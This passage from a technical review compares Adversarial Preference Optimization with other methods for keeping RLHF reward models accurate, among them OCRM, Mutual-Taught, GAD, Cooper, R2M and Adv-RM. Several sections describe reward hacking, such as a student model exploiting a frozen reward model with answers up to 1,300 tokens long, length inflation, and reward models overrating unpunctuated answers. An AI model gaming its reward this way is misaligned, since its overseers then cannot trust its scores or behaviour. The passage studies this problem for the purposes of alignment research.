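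The policy trained with the fixed reward model also kept improving through all three rounds, according to both evaluators. If drift had badly damaged the fixed reward model, its policy's scores should have levelled off or fallen, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Three rounds of best-of-four sampling may be too little optimization for the problem to appear. The problem may also have appeared without the evaluators detecting it, since they are fixed reward models too.

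Even a clearly growing lead would have two possible explanations, because APO's reward model differs from the baseline both in having seen golden responses and in being updated each round. A third run, with the round 1 APO reward model frozen for rounds 2 and 3, would show how much the updates contribute. Cheng and colleagues didn't include such a run, although later work on other methods has made this comparison.

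Sequential APO did best in round 2 and then fell below plain RJS in round 3. Over the same step, its reward model's test accuracy rose from 63.61% to 64.23%, and in round 3 it was more accurate than the standard APO reward model on both the test and validation sets. So a reward model can become more accurate on the original human pairs while becoming worse at training the policy. This weakens the main evidence for APO's reward models, which is their accuracy on those pairs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and point to the reward model's calibration error, which had reached 0.104. RJS uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration can't have caused the decline by itself, but it may be a symptom of the overfitting.

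It is also unclear which reward model produced the RJS results. Alpaca's first-round scores with APO are 1.610 and 1.251 in both versions of the paper, but the first preprint attributes them to the reward model with 64.17% accuracy and the conference version to the one with 66.73%. Two different reward models would often pick different samples as the best of four, so the resulting policies would be unlikely to match to three decimal places on both evaluators. Most likely, the conference version kept the old scores and changed the name of the reward model. If so, this row doesn't measure the effect of the more accurate reward model, and the three-round comparison may have the same problem.

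The first preprint also includes a control that the conference version leaves out. Cheng and colleagues used RJS to train a policy with the reward model that had extra training but no golden pairs. This policy scored 1.534 on the broad evaluator, compared with 1.546 for plain RJS and 1.610 for APO. In this case the gain came from the golden pairs rather than the extra training, though the gain is small and the extra training used the very low learning rate.

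### Fine-tuning on the golden responses instead

A developer who has 20,000 golden responses could simply fine-tune the policy to imitate them. Cheng and colleagues tried this and concluded that using the golden data in APO "can be more effective". On the broad evaluator, the scores for Alpaca are:

| Training of Alpaca | Uses golden responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.246 |
| RJS with APO | Yes | 1.610 |
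| RRHF with APO | Yes | 1.988 |
| Fine-tuning on golden responses | Yes | 2.179 |
| DPO | No | 2.345 |
| DPO with APO | Yes | 2.614 |

Plain fine-tuning does better than APO with RJS or RRHF. APO beats fine-tuning only with DPO, which already does so without any golden responses. The order is the same for Alpaca-2 on this evaluator, but RRHF with APO scores within 0.01 points of fine-tuning. On the HH evaluator, RRHF with APO scores higher than fine-tuning for Alpaca-2.

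The comparison therefore reflects the effect of DPO more than the best use of golden data. Imitating the golden responses raised Alpaca's score by 0.93, while using them in APO added 0.27 to DPO's score. These gains start from different baselines, so they don't show which use is better either. The natural test is to fine-tune on the golden responses and then run DPO with the baseline reward model, which is the usual order, but no run combines the two steps. If the resulting policy matched 2.614, a developer could get APO's benefit without retraining the reward model.

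### GPT-4 as both source and judge

GPT-4 wrote most of the golden responses and also judged the policies. APO trains the reward model to score GPT-4's answers above the policy's, so the policy's answers should come to resemble GPT-4's in some ways, such as tone, layout and typical length. If GPT-4 favors answers that resemble its own, its judgments would give the APO policies higher win rates even where people would see no improvement. Judging each pair in both orders removes the effect of position but not this bias toward similar answers.

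The broad evaluator may have a milder form of the same bias, because GPT4LLM is a dataset built with GPT-4. It is also the evaluator where APO's lead grows over three rounds and the DPO gain for Alpaca is more than three times as large as on the other. We would expect this pattern if part of the gain were stylistic, but two evaluators are too few to establish it. Cheng and colleagues don't report answer lengths, which would be an easy first check.

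The human comparison is the best safeguard against this bias, and Cheng and colleagues report that it also favored APO. But with 100 prompts, the margin of error on wins minus losses is about 16 percentage points if a third of the comparisons are ties. A test of this size can detect a large improvement, but not gains as small as those in the win-rate table.

The average scores also combine helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Stock refusals make up a quarter of the golden responses, so a policy could score higher on harmful prompts by refusing more often and score lower on ordinary ones. Separate averages for the two halves of the test set would show whether this happened.

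### What remains untested

APO is designed to protect the reward model's accuracy on the changed policy's own outputs, but no experiment measured this. All the accuracies above refer to the original HH responses. Cheng and colleagues could have measured accuracy on the new outputs by having people compare pairs of answers from, say, the round 3 policy, and then checking how often the baseline and APO reward models agreed with their choices. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a difference of about ten points, and only the evaluation would need new labels.

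Besides the lack of human-written golden responses, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only offline update methods, in which the policy trains on a batch of samples scored in advance. They say results with online methods such as PPO would strengthen the evidence, and add that APO can't guarantee that a policy never produces harmful output.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of APO. *Indirect Online Preference Optimization via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It cites APO as one of the sources for a baseline that uses an iterated form of DPO. In that baseline, the ERNIE 4.0 language model labels new answers from a 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 model, and DPO trains the Baichuan model on those labels. Human scorers rated the result 2.152 out of 3, slightly below ordinary DPO at 2.164. The baseline has neither golden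 responses nor an adversarial reward model, so its score is not evidence for or against APO.

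## Other ways to keep a reward model accurate, and when each fits

Retraining a reward model for a changed policy requires labels for responses that no annotator has compared. APO gets them by assuming that a golden response is better than any response the policy writes. Other methods reweight the old human labels, treat the policy's progress as the label, copy a stronger model, or check answers automatically. Several of the studies also compared training against a frozen reward model and an updated one.

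### New weights for old labels

Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) is the method that Ackermann and colleagues derived from their analysis of drift. It needs no new responses or labels. It retrains the reward model on the original human pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

$$w(x,y^w,y^l) = \frac{\pi^i(y^w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y^l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y^w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y^l\mid x)}$$

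The probability that people prefer $y^w$ cancels out of the formula because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. With these weights, the expected loss on the old pairs equals the loss on labeled pairs from the current policy. Given unlimited data, the reward model would reach $\theta^*$, the parameters that ordinary RLHF misses once the policy has changed.

With limited data, the weights can vary too much to be useful. Suppose both answers in a pair have 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the current policy makes each token 10% more likely than the first policy did. The pair's weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. A few such pairs can outweigh the rest of the data, and Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weighting also can't supply missing information, such as how people would judge a 600-word answer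 when the old pairs contain only answers of 50 to 150 words.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights heavily. With $P_i$ and $P_1$ as the probabilities of the two responses under the current and first policies, they use

$$w' = \left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that the policy has become 100 million times less likely to produce still has a weight of 0.98, so at these settings the correction does almost no reweighting.

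To limit the time spent retraining, OCRM works in stages. It trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with new weights and continues. Each new stage also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, because the reward model should now be accurate there. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. A gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The table gives the percentage of answers that it scored above a reference answer.

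| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF (%) | OCRM, three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summarization and modest for chat. Only the first row is an average of several runs. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the summarization win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

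In a single-run ablation, about two thirds of OCRM's gain over PPO came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference point scored 67.5%, and full OCRM scored 71.7%. The other 4.2 points came with the retrained reward models, but the weights used in retraining may not be the reason. The weights were nearly equal, and a retrained reward model could help because its random errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 on the weights and found no clear trend, but they did not try zero, which would make the weights equal. In their toy problem they used the full weights, and the retrained network became accurate again around the current policy. Weighted retraining therefore works when the variance is manageable, but the language-model results are weak evidence for it.

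OCRM suits a developer who collected preference pairs from a known policy and has no good source of golden answers. It requires the probability of every old response under the model that wrote it, which rules out most public preference data, including the HH data in the APO experiments.

### The policy's own progress as the label

If training improves the policy, its new answers should usually be better than its old ones. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to label pairs. It first updates the policy with DPO on samples scored by the current reward model. The old and new policies then answer a separate set of prompts, and the reward model trains to score the new answer above the old one. The updated reward model guides the next policy update.

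The Mutual-Taught experiments started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. Their main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, adjusted for length. Three rounds of iterative DPO with a fixed reward model raised the policy's win rate from 23.1% to 47.2%, while two policy updates with Mutual-Taught raised it to 54.1%. Mutual-Taught used only two thirds of the prompts for the policy, because the rest were reserved for the reward model.

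Most of this lead seems to come from the comparisons between old and new answers. The full method also trains the reward model on pairs that the original reward model labeled, so that it doesn't forget what it had learned. When Shi and colleagues used only those pairs, the policy's AlpacaEval score fell by 6.3 points. The final reward model was also better for training another model, Mistral 7B, which reached 46.8% with it and 42.0% with the original one.

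An update can also make the policy worse, and then the labels are wrong. Mutual-Taught has three safeguards:

- It saves several versions of the policy during each update and keeps the one with the highest win rate against the previous policy on 2,000 prompts.
- It stops training if that win rate is below 60%.
- It discards a pair if the new answer scores far below the old one, by more than one standard deviation of the old answers' scores.

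In a test with four smaller updates, the first three had win rates of 63.5%, 67.3% and 65.1%, and the AlpacaEval score rose each time. The fourth had a win rate of 57.7%, so the 60% rule would have rejected it, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 44.9% to 40.3%.

However, all three safeguards rely on the previous reward model, whose scores the policy has just been trained to raise. Suppose this reward model overrates length and the policy's answers grow from 150 words to 600. The new answers get higher scores, so the update passes every check, and the reward model then trains on pairs in which the longer answer wins. APO would pair the same 600-word answer with a golden answer and label the golden answer the winner, which works against the error. The two methods' labels are compatible when the golden answer is better than the new one and the new one is better than the old. APO fails when the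 policy surpasses its golden answers, while Mutual-Taught fails when the policy gets worse in a way that its reward model doesn't detect.

Mutual-Taught is the better choice when the policy's answers are already as good as any available golden answers. A developer should check each update with an independent judge or a small sample of human comparisons.

### Golden answers without human preferences

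The method most similar to APO is Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Microsoft Research introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). GAD trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available. The reward model learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, using the same Bradley–Terry loss that APO uses for golden pairs, and the student learns to raise the score its own answers receive.

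GAD has no human-preference term, so in theory its game ends with the student imitating the teacher, which is GAD's aim but would be a limitation for APO. GAD also updates both models on every batch of 256 prompts, while APO retrains its reward model once per round. GAD updates the student with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

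Chi and colleagues collected about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, ten times the number of golden responses in the APO experiments. The student and reward model trained on them for one pass, followed by two passes of adversarial training. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer alongside one of its own, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from the same source, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 52.1 with GAD. Scores fell in a narrow range, with the teacher at 51.7, only 1.7 points above the untrained student, but GAD beat plain fine-tuning for all five students on this test. Human raters also preferred it in most comparisons. These results show that an adversarial stage can improve the student further after fine-tuning on the same golden answers, which the APO experiments didn't test.

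**Frozen and updated reward models.** Chi and colleagues also directly tested APO's central idea. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, froze it, and trained a reward model for two passes to tell its answers from the teacher's. They then froze the reward model and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward model with answers that were unlike the teacher's and ran to as many as 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the reward model instead, training stayed stable to the end. Both reward models had learned from the teacher's answers, so the difference comes from the updates.

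This is good evidence that updates matter in long online training, but it doesn't show how much they contribute to APO's results. The frozen reward model had no human pairs to constrain it, so it was probably easier to exploit than an ordinary one. It was also used for hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, which put far more pressure on a reward model than APO's three rounds. Even with updates, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. Chi and colleagues also considered length when choosing which saved version of each student to report.

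Ablations by Chi and colleagues suggest that APO could be improved by first fine-tuning the policy on the golden responses. Without initial fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to the large gap between the student and its teacher, which makes the teacher's answers too easy to recognize. GPT-4's answers are also too easy to recognize in APO's golden pairs, and fine-tuning the policy first would narrow that gap with little extra compute.

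**Keeping older samples.** A reward model that trains only on the latest responses can get worse at recognizing earlier mistakes. If the policy stops giving unhelpful refusals, the reward model no longer trains on them and may score them too highly when they reappear. Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, modify GAD by taking half of each reward-model batch from a pool of 4,096 recent pairs, which covers about 16 updates. The policy still trains only on fresh responses.

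The older samples also make the reward model respond less sharply to sudden changes in the policy. In the earlier example, 60% of golden answers cite a source and the policy has overshot to 90%. With fresh samples alone, the ideal reward model scores an answer with a source 1.79 points below one without. If 70% of the older samples cite a source, an equal mix of old and fresh samples has 80%, and the penalty falls to 0.98. The smaller penalty is less accurate for the current policy but also less likely to make it overshoot in the other direction. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces the reward model's error if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias that the older samples add. They don't show how often this condition holds.

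They compared the two versions of GAD with two students, three judges and four sets of prompts. Older samples improved the score in all 24 comparisons, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points for each student and judge. The reward models in both versions trained on the same number of pairs. The comparisons are far from independent because they share prompts and models, but the experiment used three random seeds per student. The same runs are also an independent check on GAD, whose average lead over plain fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

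Training also looked steadier with older samples. Over 748 updates, the standard GAD reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored most of the student's answers above the teacher's. The version with older samples fell below 50% once. These counts come from a single run of each version, and they depend on the student as well as the reward model.

APO's standard version trains each round's reward model on only the latest samples. Samples from earlier rounds are already available, so adding them would be easy to test. The benefit might be smaller than in GAD, because APO's reward model also trains on human pairs, which stay the same every round.

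GAD is better than APO when the aim is to copy a stronger model and there are no human preference pairs. APO makes more sense when people's preferences differ from the stronger model's typical responses and the human pairs cover those differences.

### Verified answers, hidden states and searches for errors

On math problems, a program can check answers against a known solution. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a program to update a reward model during training. The reward model learns to prefer an answer the program accepts over a wrong version of it written by a language model. With a frozen reward model, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 54.9% to a reported 38.9%, although the five benchmark scores behind the second figure average only 29.2%. Updating the reward model prevented this collapse and raised accuracy to 58.0%, but using the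 program's verdict as the reward, without a reward model, did almost as well at 57.5%.

Huang and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed for each update. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes as it processes a response. Each update changes only a small added module and the final scoring layer. With Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, compared with 31.0% when they updated the scoring layer without hidden states. However, R2M takes its training pairs from the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so no outside information corrects the reward model when it overrates a response.

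Another approach is to find a reward model's errors before the policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Using it, they found that a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA gave high scores to some answers without punctuation. They then added about 1,000 bad answers to the human preference data as rejected responses and retrained the reward model. Policies trained with the new reward model improved for two to three times as many steps, but their best score in a test with a gold reward model rose only slightly. The method takes three times as much computing power as ordinary RLHF, and it misses any error that both reward models share.

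| Method | What it requires | When to prefer it to APO |
|---|---|---|
| OCRM | Probabilities of the old responses under the model that wrote them | The human pairs come from a known policy, and there are no good golden answers |
| Mutual-Taught | A reliable starting reward model and an independent check on each update | The policy is already as good as the available golden answers |
| GAD, ideally with older samples | Many answers from a stronger model | The aim is to copy that model, and there are no human pairs |
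| Cooper | A program that can confirm correct answers | The tasks have definite answers, but the program rejects many correct ones |
| R2M | Access to the policy's hidden states and a reliable starting reward model | Full retraining of the reward model costs too much |
| Adv-RM | Two reward models with different errors, and three times the computing power | The reward model has to stay fixed while the policy trains |
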